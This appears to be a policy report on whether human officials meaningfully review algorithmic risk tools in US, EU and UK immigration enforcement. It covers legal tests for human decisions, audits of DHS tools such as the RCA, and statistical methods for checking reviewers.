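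The board can read Frontex's audits and the files of the committee that advises on the indicators, and it has to publish an annual report. That gives it a fair chance of spotting an indicator aimed at Detroit, and its recommendations could get a bad indicator withdrawn. But it only has to meet twice a year and can't impose changes. It also doesn't review individual applications, so it can't help an official who has until Tuesday evening to decide about Lucía.

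Preparations for some of the other safeguards are behind schedule. In a March 2026 report, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the data protection impact assessment for ETIAS would not be ready, and complained that the Commission had not supplied legal guidance due in 2024. The Ligue des droits humains has brought a new case, in which the EU Court of Justice must consider whether Belgium's ETIAS law defines security risks too broadly. A ruling that it does could narrow the grounds for refusal, but the question before the court does not concern how carefully officials review hits.

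Once ETIAS starts, the Central Unit will have to publish yearly figures on automatic approvals, its own checks, applications that each country processed manually, refusals by nationality and missed deadlines. Outsiders could use these figures to spot a nationality with an unusual number of refusals. But the regulation does not require separate figures for profiling hits or any measure of how often officials were right.

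The EU will have data to partly check officials' decisions, because the Entry/Exit System records who leaves on time. If the people officials approve despite an immigration profiling hit leave on time as often as everyone else, the approvals were probably right. Refused applicants will not appear in those records, so a profile could look harmless merely because officials turned away the riskiest people who fit it. Refusals also feed into the statistics that define future risks, which could create a feedback loop like the one in the example of the couples.

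## What the law counts as a human decision, and how people can challenge one

EU law forbids a Spanish official from refusing Lucía's trip automatically because she fits a profile. Most laws on automated decisions are less specific. They attach safeguards to decisions that depend heavily on software, so an agency can avoid the safeguards by showing that a human really decided. American, EU and British law define a human decision differently, and an officer who almost always agrees with the software may or may not count as having made one.

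### "A principal basis" in the United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, sent federal agencies memo M-25-21, which requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

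The memo presumes that many immigration tools are high-impact, including face searches in public places and risk assessments for detention or travel. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing and should normally publish a summary of its reasons. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under the memo, so the memo does not cover the RCA and would not cover an American version of IPIC.

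In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active uses of AI as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It listed another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", many of them at ICE and CBP. Even if all 51 were also on the memo's list of presumed high-impact uses, DHS exempted nearly half of its uses on that list from the memo's safeguards. Tech Policy Press gives 55 and 49 because it counts all 238 entries in the inventory, active or not. DHS did classify some controversial uses as high-impact. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 35 high-impact uses in law enforcement alone.

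ELITE, which finds addresses for arrests, is one of the 46. DHS argued that the tool only extracts and tidies addresses, that officers validate them, and that enforcement decisions depend on the full investigation. The point about officers is weak, because OMB states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The point about addresses is stronger, because under a footnote in the memo, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision, and a model that copies an address from a warrant does not choose whom to arrest. But the address determines which home officers visit, so a mistake by the model can send ICE to a family it had no other reason to visit.

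The scope of "a principal basis" depends largely on the word "a". Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, written about an earlier memo with the same phrase, argues that a principal basis must be an important factor but need not be the predominant one. On that reading, a decision could have several principal bases, and an address from ELITE would probably be one of them. DHS has applied the phrase much more narrowly, and has often exempted a tool because a person reviews its output. According to Just Security, DHS originally presumed that all its immigration uses of AI affected people's rights, then reversed that presumption for many of them once it applied the narrow reading.

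The broad reading fits the wording better but is hard to apply, because officers use many pieces of information. An agency that has to run full tests on every search tool will have less time for the dangerous ones.

The federal personnel office has a more practical test, although it covers only hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) tells agencies to look at what actually justifies a decision. The AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official reviews the underlying documents and would reach the same result from them. It is a principal basis if officials just approve the output, even if the procedure includes a review. Written reasons that only restate the AI's do not count as the official's own justification.

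Kupor consulted OMB, but the memo gives the personnel office's views, and DHS does not have to apply them to arrests or detention. So far, the government has explained what counts as a human decision more clearly for federal job applicants than for people in ICE custody.

### How DHS revised its list

An AI system can have the high-impact label without having the required safeguards. In January, Mobile Fortify had the label, but FedScoop reported that ICE had not finished the impact assessment, had no adequate fail-safe and had set up no way to appeal. Agencies were supposed to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply by April 3, 2026. In an update dated June 12, DHS said it now had sufficient monitoring for harms to privacy and civil rights but gave no results, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*.

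FedScoop compared the revised inventory DHS posted in July with the January version and found that CBP had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted the safeguards it previously reported. DHS also downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition, but explained that the outputs were not a principal basis for any decision. ICE moved its licence plate reader, which DHS had earlier listed as operational since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, where most of the safeguards are not compulsory. By contrast, DHS upgraded a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact, but then marked an appeal process for it as "not applicable".

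Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is less risky than it thought, "the file gets thinner". That makes a mistaken downgrade hard to detect, because the evidence that would reveal the mistake is lost when the system loses its higher-risk label.

Agencies can also avoid safeguards through waivers. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman objected that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. The waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, and OMB requires agencies to recertify any waiver of the high-impact safeguards every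 year and report it within 30 days. The new power therefore probably matters most for rules that DHS set for itself, such as the surveillance ban.

### When a score is the decision in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Governments can authorise such decisions by law, but must add safeguards. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having software produce a score and a person sign the decision.

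The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, considered a similar question in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions and it did not.

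The ban applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The judges held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. No human took part in the calculation, and the score affected people significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

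The German court had also pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that having humans at the banks did not change the result, because they followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. A legal commentary published by Mondaq argues that a real decision by a bank employee would still take the loan outside the ban, but only if the employee actually deliberates. The judges relied on what happened to people with poor scores and did not examine how hard any employee had thought, which is much harder to prove.

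The *SCHUFA* ruling could help someone like Lucía. In ETIAS, Frontex sets the risk indicators and a Spanish official decides on her application, much as SCHUFA supplied scores to lenders. She would struggle to prove that the official signed her refusal without thinking about it. But if Spain refused almost everyone with a profiling hit, her lawyer could cite *SCHUFA* and argue that the hit itself was the decision. No court has yet applied the ruling to ETIAS, and a judge might distinguish an official who has a legal duty to assess each person from a bank that is free to choose its borrowers.

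### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess the risk a traveller poses or help officials examine asylum and visa applications. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Agencies that use these systems must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

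Reyes, the hypothetical ICE officer, has all of these and still detains a man she would rather release, because her office blames officers only for releases, a practice Article 14 does not prohibit.

The AI Act also has an exemption that resembles the American argument over "a principal basis". A system on the high-risk list is exempt from the requirements if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A European agency could try to claim this exemption for software that copies addresses from warrants, but not for a listed system that profiles people, because the Act always treats such systems as high-risk. M-25-21 has no equivalent limit, so an American agency can try to rebut any presumption.

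Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification (identifying people, typically at a distance, without their active involvement). Two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. In the earlier face-matching example, one reviewer who knew the software's verdict confirmed about 21 of 67 false matches, or 31 percent. If a second reviewer made mistakes at the same rate but independently, both would confirm only about six of the 67. They would also confirm fewer true matches, about 86 percent instead of 93. In practice, the second reviewer would catch fewer false matches than this estimate suggests, because a lookalike who fools one person is likely to fool another.

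The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An agency cannot make that decision itself. But the check is easiest to remove in the fields where it would be most useful, because a false match there is most likely to lead to detention.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as migration. ETIAS could have until the end of 2030 to comply if it starts operating early enough.

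### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR's rule after leaving the EU, then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but lets ministers make regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify. The government could therefore loosen or tighten the test for its own departments, subject to Parliament's approval.

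The Act changed the consequences of failing the test more than the test itself. The old rule prohibited significant decisions by software alone, with a few exceptions. The new one generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. IPIC uses health markers, so those limits could matter if a court found that its caseworkers were not meaningfully involved.

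The ICO's draft guidance requires human review before the decision takes effect. Under its older guidance on AI, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. This rule sensibly makes the agency produce the evidence, because the person affected has no access to it. The ICO has not yet announced whether IPIC meets these standards, because Privacy International's complaint is still open.

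### An officer who agrees 98 percent of the time

Suppose an officer reviews 500 recommendations a year from a machine-learning tool and accepts 490 of them. As with ICE's override rate, that acceptance rate alone does not show how well the officer reviews them.

The legal tests give different answers depending on how he works:

| Test | Novak studies every file and writes his own reasons | Novak glances at the screen and clicks "Accept" |
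|---|---|---|
| US, as DHS has often applied it | Human decision | Human decision, because someone reviewed the output |
| US, "important factor" reading | AI is probably a principal basis | AI is a principal basis |
| US, personnel office's test for hiring | Human decision | AI is a principal basis |
| EU, *SCHUFA* | Uncertain | The recommendation is probably the decision |
| UK, 2025 Act | Human involvement is probably meaningful | Human involvement is probably not meaningful |

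DHS's approach and the broad "important factor" reading both treat the two versions of Novak alike. This is a serious problem for DHS's approach, because it gives the careless Novak's agency no reason to improve his work. It is less of a problem for the "important factor" reading, which would at least require the agency to test the tool and train Novak in both cases.

The EU answer for the careful Novak is uncertain because his overall rate doesn't show which recommendations he rejected. Suppose 50 of the 500 recommendations were to detain someone and 450 were to release. If all ten of his rejections were of recommendations to detain, he followed 80 percent of those recommendations. If all ten were of recommendations to release, he detained everyone the tool recommended detaining. The second pattern looks much more like the lenders who refused almost everyone with a poor score. He could still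 argue that he decided each case from the file, but he would need his written reasons to prove it.

The tests also differ in their consequences. If Novak's decisions count as automated in the EU, they are unlawful unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards. In the UK, his agency must offer the safeguards in the 2025 Act. In the US, the agency must follow M-25-21, but the memo is an instruction from the White House to other parts of the executive branch, so a man Novak detained could not easily sue to enforce it.

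### What the person finds out

To use any of these tests, people have to know that software was involved. Agencies often do not tell them:

| Tool | What the person learns | How they can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| RCA | ICE's custody decision | A bond hearing, where the law allows one, before a judge who does not see the RCA's results |
| Hurricane Score (until 2026) | The level of monitoring | No appeal against the score |
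| Mobile Fortify | That an officer took a photo | No appeal process as of January 2026 |
| Flags on US asylum applications | Nothing, unless an officer gets permission to raise the finding | By answering what the officer raises |
| IPIC | Any action the Home Office takes, but not IPIC's recommendation | By challenging the action |
| ETIAS | That a country refused, and on what general ground | An appeal in that country |

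Immigration judges have a good reason not to see the RCA's results. A judge who has not seen a risk level cannot defer to it, so the bond hearing gives the detained person a fresh decision. But if the RCA counted somebody else's conviction, the detained person's lawyer cannot point that out, and the judge cannot tell ICE that its score was wrong. Judges could avoid both problems by deciding on bond first and looking at the score afterwards.

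The Hurricane Score had the high-impact label but no appeal process, and DHS did not explain in its inventory what prevented one. No obvious obstacle would have kept ICE from correcting a wrong score. OMB lets agencies adapt an existing review process, and officers already reviewed each monitoring case periodically. During those reviews, they could have shown people the number of violations on record and asked whether it was right.

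The Home Office doesn't tell people that IPIC picked their case. If it accepted that its caseworkers were not meaningfully involved, the 2025 Act would generally require it to inform people about the automated decision. It maintains that a caseworker always decides, so it sees no such duty. As a result, someone who has never heard of IPIC can't argue that the caseworker wasn't meaningfully involved.

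Lucía would learn more, because if Spain refuses her, it has to name the authority that decided, state the ground and tell her how to appeal. But the ground could be simply that she poses an illegal immigration risk, with no mention of the indicator she matched. She might send proof of her job and her return ticket without realising that the official was worried about her age and education. She would also have to appeal under Spanish law from Colombia. In the air passenger case, the EU Court of Justice suggested a compromise in which passengers get enough information to understand how the criteria work and the court sees the criteria themselves.

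### Why unseen errors last

Some errors that would be obvious to the person affected are hard for an officer to notice. If a record wrongly lists a robbery conviction, the man it describes knows he was never convicted, but the officer sees only the record. The man also has a much stronger reason to look for the mistake.

Suppose 1,000 people have a wrong fact in their records, and officers notice 5 percent of these errors on their own. The agency corrects 50. Now suppose it shows everyone the facts behind their score. If 60 percent of the remaining 950 people recognise the error, and half of those can prove it, then

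errors corrected = 50 + 950 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 335

These figures are invented, and people who have no lawyer or don't share a language with the officer would do worse. But even if only a modest share of the people affected responded, they would find far more errors than the officers do.

Showing people their own records would not reveal a bad rule, such as ICE's miscoding of protection-order violations. With a good lawyer, the people affected could have spotted the conflict with the law, but they probably could not have discovered that ICE had built it into the software.

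People can't question a tool they have never heard of. Mackler cites records showing that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. The immigration service expanded its tool for flagging asylum applications nationwide before anyone had approved the privacy assessment required by law. Mackler proposes telling people when AI contributes to a decision about them, letting them challenge it, and suspending any system without a published privacy assessment.

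### Why agencies keep the details secret

The Home Office's main reasons for secrecy are that people could game IPIC's rules or learn whom it plans to target next. US officials could make a similar case for the asylum flags. Mackler notes that the tool monitors lawyers and other application preparers as a network, so telling one applicant about a flag could warn a fraudulent preparer before investigators have finished. Companies have another reason for secrecy, since competitors could copy their methods. SCHUFA relied on trade secrecy, and the firms that sell software to ICE could do the same.

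Some claims of secrecy are less convincing. In the inventory that DHS published at the end of 2024, agencies had to describe the risks of their tools and how they managed those risks. Just Security found that CBP gave the same answer for every tool that affected rights or safety and had no deadline extension, which was that the information "may be law enforcement sensitive". One of these tools was CBP One, an app that asylum seekers used at the border, even though DHS had published extensive details about its AI a few months earlier. CBP can hardly have considered whether each tool needed secrecy if it used identical wording for all of them.

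Even the good reasons for secrecy mostly concern plans, filters, thresholds and weights, and rarely justify hiding a person's own record after the agency has acted on it. The woman in the SCHUFA case could have identified wrong data without knowing how many points it had taken off her score. Once Novak has detained a man, telling him which conviction the software counted won't help him avoid arrest, but it lets him say that the conviction is someone else's.

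## What audits have found, and how to test whether review works

Auditors can find mistakes in decisions when the people affected can't see the record, because auditors can demand an agency's files and question its staff. Most audits of US immigration enforcement come from the DHS inspector general, who sits inside the department, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. They have often checked whether officers completed reviews and wrote down reasons, but they do not appear to have had someone decide a sample of cases again to see whether the officers were right.

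### Two audits of the detention tool

For the 2015 audit of the RCA, the DHS OIG conducted more than 100 interviews, visited eight sites and searched ICE's database directly. It concluded that the tool was "not effective in determining which aliens to release or under what conditions". Much of the evidence was a count. In 228,095 decisions, the tool made no recommendation 18.4 percent of the time, and officers overrode it 21.9 percent of the time. (Officers had nothing to override when the tool made no recommendation. Without those cases, the rate is about 27 percent.)

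A count of overrides can't establish this conclusion, though it may well be right. ICE replied with the same statistic, pointing out that overrides had since fallen. The auditors responded with a better argument than their original one, writing that ICE seemed to measure only whether officers completed the assessment and whether it matched "the decisions officers would already make". They had also noticed that headquarters did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended releasing them, which it could have observed directly.

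The inspector general reviewed the RCA again in 2024. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, ICE had skipped the assessment for 79,977 of 244,376 people it detained in fiscal year 2023. The office that oversaw the process had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE never reassigned its job. So when ICE removed the release recommendation that June, no office was responsible for overseeing how officers used the tool.

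New York had the highest completion rate in the auditors' table, with officers filling in the assessment in 100 percent of cases. But they detained almost everyone regardless of the result. By the plaintiffs' count in *Velesaca*, the office released one person between January 2024 and February 2025.

The auditors came closest to testing human judgment when they read the written reasons for 266 releases against the tool's advice and found most of them insufficient. But an officer can make a good decision and explain it badly. ICE had released 11,754 people against the tool's advice over two years, including 11,608 with a high flight risk rating. The auditors could have tested both the officers' decisions and the score by counting how many of those released absconded. HSToday reports no such count and mentions no sample from the roughly 328,000 cases in which ICE followed the advice to detain.

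ICE agreed to write a formal policy for the tool and put an office in charge of it. The inspector general has since closed the policy recommendation but still lists the one about the office as open.

### Reviews that ICE could not count

People on electronic monitoring are supposed to get a review when they enrol and every 30 days after that. At each review, an officer decides whether to move them to lighter monitoring, such as from an ankle monitor to a phone app. GAO's *Alternatives to Detention* (2022) found that ICE kept no data on whether these reviews took place. Officials in four field offices said they held reviews less often than required, in one office as rarely as every six months. Officials in two other offices said they met the deadline.

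GAO then looked for indirect signs of review in the contractor's records for 2018 to 2020. Among people still awaiting a court decision whose technology had changed at least once, about 48 percent had waited more than six months for the first change. The median wait was 110 days in New York and 327 in Houston. An officer can review a case and sensibly change nothing, so a long wait doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the case. But the figures leave out everyone whose technology never changed.

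ICE began using the Hurricane Score during this period to inform decisions about monitoring. DHS could describe the score as one factor in an officer's review, but ICE could not show that the reviews had happened. DHS agreed to GAO's recommendations, which included a way to record each review. That would give ICE a count of reviews, but an officer could still record one without opening the file.

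### Face recognition and AI policy

In a 16-month audit of face recognition at CBP and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), GAO found that CBP was not fully protecting travellers' privacy, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition audit shows U.S. Customs has some privacy and notification work*. Defense Daily's *CBP Exceeding Facial Recognition Accuracy Goal But Privacy Matters Need Work* reports that GAO also found, apparently in the same audit, that the software exceeded CBP's own accuracy requirement for passengers leaving by air. That result covers airport matching, where the gallery is small. Neither account mentions a test of the officers who take over when the software finds no match.

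A separate GAO audit in 2021 found that, of 14 federal agencies that used outside organizations' face recognition systems in criminal investigations, only one knew which systems its employees were using. This is a more basic problem, because nobody can test how well staff check a match if the agency doesn't know they ran the search.

In an early 2025 report on how DHS governs AI, the inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but named 20 areas that needed work, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The auditors also found that DHS had kept 66 uses of AI out of its public inventory without a formal justification. Nextgov later noted that ICE's face recognition system was one of them.

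A year later GAO checked the new inventory and found that it contained the required information. EconoTimes points out that this did not establish whether any of the tools were accurate. The White House's 2024 memo explicitly required agencies to test whether a tool performs worse for some demographic groups. The 2025 memo does not repeat this requirement, so auditors checking compliance no longer have to look for such tests.

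Two inspector general reports from late 2026 also address the conditions for good review more than the review itself. One found a "significant weakness" in how TSA's face matching protects passengers' data, but the details are classified (Cope and Ladun, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, 2026). Kimery (*DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*, 2026) adds that a contractor could extract images of passports and driving licences without TSA knowing. The other, published in December, found that DHS had hired and trained deportation officers too quickly (Scripps News, *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training*, 2026).

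| Audit | What the auditors checked | How close they came to testing human review |
|---|---|---|
| RCA, 2015 | Time, cost, overrides | Counted disagreements but not who was right |
| Border face recognition, 2020 | Software accuracy, privacy, notices | Apparently not at all |
| Monitoring reviews, 2022 | Whether reviews took place | Found that ICE could not tell |
| RCA, 2024 | Completion, written reasons | Judged the reasons for releases against advice |
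| AI governance, 2025 | Policies and inventory | Apparently not at all |
| AI inventory, 2026 | Required fields | Not at all |
| TSA face matching, 2026 | Data protection | Not in the public findings |
| Officer training, 2026 | Hiring and training | Looked at preparation for the job |

### Cuts to the offices that check

In March 2025 DHS moved to dismiss nearly all the staff of three internal watchdogs: the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints and advised on policy, and the ombudsman offices for immigration detention and for citizenship and immigration services. DHS said the offices obstructed enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, DHS said it would still carry out the offices' legally required duties, but it had far fewer people to do so.

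By late 2026 DHS was inspecting its detention centres less consistently than before. GAO's *Immigration Detention*, published in November, found that three of the four DHS bodies that inspected them had changed how often they did so or had stopped. ICE had not worked out how these changes affected its oversight. Over roughly the same period, the average number of people in detention grew by more than half, to 61,817. The inspections cover matters such as medical care and food, so they would not have caught a wrong risk score. But people with a complaint about an officer's decision now have fewer places inside DHS to take it.

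The inspector general's office has come under pressure too. In February 2026 Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, asked it for a list of all its ongoing investigations, according to reporting by The Hill that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) summarises. Senator Tammy Duckworth said the office had received "repeated tacit threats" in the form of reminders that the secretary can cancel its investigations. The office has kept publishing critical reports, including the one on training.

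### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose Imani and Paul each review 1,000 recommendations to detain or release, and 50 of them are wrong. Imani rejects exactly those 50, while Paul rejects 50 at random.

| | Imani | Paul | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 50 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 47 or 48 | 0 |
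| Wrong final decisions | 0 | about 95 | 50 |

Paul almost doubles the number of wrong decisions, so the agency would do better without him. An auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell him from Imani. Setting a target for that rate would make things worse, because an officer who must reject 5 percent of recommendations can easily do so the way Paul does.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to test whether officers catch errors is to give them recommendations that the auditor knows are wrong. The auditor could take a closed case, change the names, and add a conviction that belongs to a man with a different date of birth. The case then goes into an officer's queue, and the system blocks the officer's decision before anyone acts on it. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly by adding pictures of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

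If the auditor plants 20 such errors, Imani should catch nearly all of them and Paul about one. The chance that Paul catches five or more by luck is about one in 400. Telling a fairly good officer from a very good one takes more cases. If p is the share of planted errors an officer catches and n is the number planted, then

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an officer who catches 60 percent of planted errors, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points with 20 planted errors and about 10 points with 100. An agency could reach 100 quickly by pooling the results for a whole office. It should also count how often officers reject recommendations known to be right in ordinary cases, because an officer who rejects every recommendation will catch every planted error.

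This method works for wrong facts and misapplied rules but not for predictions, since nobody knows whether an invented person would have absconded. Officers who know about the test will probably check more carefully while it lasts, so the result may not hold after the testing stops.

The auditor has to record both whether an officer noticed the error and what she decided. Reyes, the ICE officer who detains a man she would rather send home, would notice the wrong conviction but might detain him anyway, because her office blames officers only for releases. If the auditor looked only at her decision, she would seem to have missed the error, and the agency would send her on a course she doesn't need.

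### Direction, time and second opinions

Splitting overrides by direction takes almost no extra work, since the agency already has the data. The 2024 audit shows that ICE released 3 percent of the people whom the tool recommended detaining. We would also need to know how often officers detained people when the tool recommended something milder to tell whether they were resisting the tool or just favoring one outcome.

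The time an officer spends on each case is also easy to log, but averages can mislead. Suppose an officer accepts 90 recommendations in 30 seconds each and spends 25 minutes on each of ten others. The average is about three minutes, which sounds reasonable for a simple file, but nine out of ten people's cases got only half a minute. An auditor should look at the fastest cases and ask whether anyone could have read the file in that time. A long time is weaker evidence of review, because the officer may have left the case open while away.

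In a blind second decision, another officer decides the same case from the same file without seeing the score or the first officer's answer. The raw rate of agreement will be high wherever nearly everyone gets the same result. If two officers each detain 90 percent of people, they will agree 82 percent of the time even if they decide by lottery. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

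kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two officers would each release 10 of 100 people and they agree in 88 cases. They would agree in 82 by chance, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the ten people the first officer would release, the second would release only four. In New York, where the office detained 99.8 percent, two officers detaining at that rate would agree 99.6 percent of the time by chance, so their agreement would not show how good either officer's decisions were.

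A second decision on the same case shows only whether reviewers agree, and colleagues can agree on the wrong answer. Officers in an office that detains everyone will confirm each other's detentions. Some second reviewers should therefore come from outside the chain of command, such as retired immigration judges.

### Checking the cases nobody flagged

All of these measures start from cases that reached a reviewer. To find out what the software or an earlier sorting step left out, someone has to check a random sample of the rest.

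*DHS Report* (2026), a news item based on a DHS statement, describes an inspector general's report on 3.1 million leads about possible visa overstays from 2021 to 2024. ICE classed almost 97 percent of them as "Non-Priority", though the item does not say whether software did the sorting. Of the 2.8 million non-priority leads that went to ICE's deportation branch, officers investigated only five and made two arrests. ICE could not have investigated millions of people, so sorting them was reasonable, although DHS presented the outcome as negligence by the Biden administration. Officers chose those five because they already looked like possible threats, so an auditor can't use the results to judge the leads that weren't investigated.

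A random sample of 3,000 files would be far more informative. When a random sample of n cases turns up no problems, statisticians use a simple rule:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

If none of the 3,000 turned out to be dangerous, the true rate would very probably be below 0.1 percent, or at most about 2,800 of the 2.8 million people. Checking them would take a small team a few weeks if it only had to read files. Random checks are harder to justify when they intrude on people's lives, as an investigation of a couple's marriage does.

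### What nobody can learn from people in detention

Even perfect records of detention cases would not show how many of the detentions were needed. Suppose ICE detains 800 of 1,000 people and releases 200, and 20 of those released abscond. If ICE had released all 1,000, the records would be consistent with anywhere from 20 to 820 people absconding (2 to 82 percent), depending on how many of the 800 would have run.

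The 10 percent rate among those released doesn't settle the question either, because officers presumably released the people they trusted most. Researchers who study bail get around this by comparing strict and lenient decision-makers who receive similar cases. Suppose a strict officer releases 20 of every 100 people and one absconds, while a lenient officer releases 50 and four abscond. The lenient officer released 30 more people and three more absconded, so about 10 percent of the people whom only the strict officer detains would have absconded if released. This method works only if the office has lenient officers and assigns cases at random, and if the lenient officers would release everyone the strict ones would.

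Some people whom ICE said it had to detain won bond hearings by challenging the 2025 detention policy and are now free. ICE could also count how many of them attend their immigration hearings. Judges chose whom to release, so these people are probably safer than the average detainee, but the count would still show how often people ICE wanted to hold appear in court after release.

The count also depends on what ICE records as absconding. *Leveraging Technology to Strengthen Immigration Enforcement* (Hankinson, 2025), testimony from a fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites two absconding rates for the monitoring program. The rate was 17 percent among all participants between late 2014 and 2020, but 84 percent, according to a leaked ICE draft, among the 47,905 people who stayed in the program until their cases ended. Hankinson uses the higher figure to argue that the program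 works badly as ICE runs it. But ICE took most people off monitoring before their cases were over, so those who stayed to the end are an unusual group. The 17 percent figure, in turn, misses anyone who disappeared after leaving the program. Whether a risk score looks accurate or useless could depend on which of these measures it is tested against.

### Four designs and the evidence for them

The simplest change would be to have officers record their own decision before they see the score. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. In the face-matching experiments, a computer's label swayed people's judgments, while examiners who had not seen the algorithm's answer complemented it well. Recording decisions first would also let an auditor measure how often officers change their minds after seeing the score, in which direction, and whether planted errors pull them from a right answer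 to a wrong one. It would do little for Reyes, who knows what her office wants before she opens the file, and it can't help where the software has already chosen which file she opens.

Hiding the score altogether goes further. Immigration judges already decide on bond without seeing the RCA's results. Canada partly does this for visitor visas. Its immigration department sorts applications using models trained on past decisions. The software can find the simplest applications eligible on its own, though an officer still checks whether the person is admissible. It can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, so officers have no machine refusal to defer to. An officer may still guess that a file reached her because it wasn't sorted as simple, and treat it with more suspicion, much as UK officials could with a "complex" label. Canada's arrangement doesn't show that hiding a score improves decisions,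 because that would require comparing officers who see it with officers who don't.

Hiding an accurate score also deprives officers of useful advice. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people matched faces better with an imperfect system's help than on their own. An agency could hide the score until the officer has decided, then use it to pick cases for a second look. This would still help catch some mistakes without letting the score influence the first decision.

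If ICE and the Home Office required reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it, accepting would no longer take less effort. There is less evidence that this would change decisions. After the settlement, New York's officers had to fill in worksheets, but they still detained nearly everyone. Written reasons are still worth having because a lawyer or judge can compare them with the file.

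Publishing changes to the rules has a better record as a way of finding mistakes. Evans and Koulish discovered the error about protection orders only because they sued for the files. The RCA stopped recommending release a year before the public learned of it. ICE told the inspector general in 2015 that it had used past cases to estimate the effects of many possible scoring changes, so it could publish that analysis with each new version. For example, it might announce that under the new rules, 900 of last month's 10,000 recommendations would have changed, 850 of them from release to detention. Outsiders could then see what the change was for without knowing the weights. But exposure did not fix the problem in New York either, so publication helps most when a court or Congress is willing to act on it.

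### Whether oversight makes bad tools acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and made two objections. First, people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Second, because the policies are based on the assumption that people can, they give agencies a reason to adopt tools that would otherwise look too flawed to use. When something goes wrong, the officer using the software takes the blame, rather than the officials who bought it.

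Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's proposal and could reject it. ICE would have struggled to justify using the RCA, since the released files contain no evidence for its weights. Mobile Fortify would have failed the oversight requirement, because ICE started using it before finishing either the impact assessment or operator training.

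Inquest's *Rigged by Design* makes a more radical version of the argument about the RCA, calling for an end to the tool and to immigration detention. It says the RCA "lends an air of legitimacy" to mass detention. Its figures show that the tool seldom recommended release, but not that anyone found detention more acceptable because of it. The agencies' own statements better support Green's version. The Home Office answered questions about IPIC by saying that a caseworker always decides, and DHS cited officers' review of ELITE's output when it excused the tool from the safeguards for high-impact AI.

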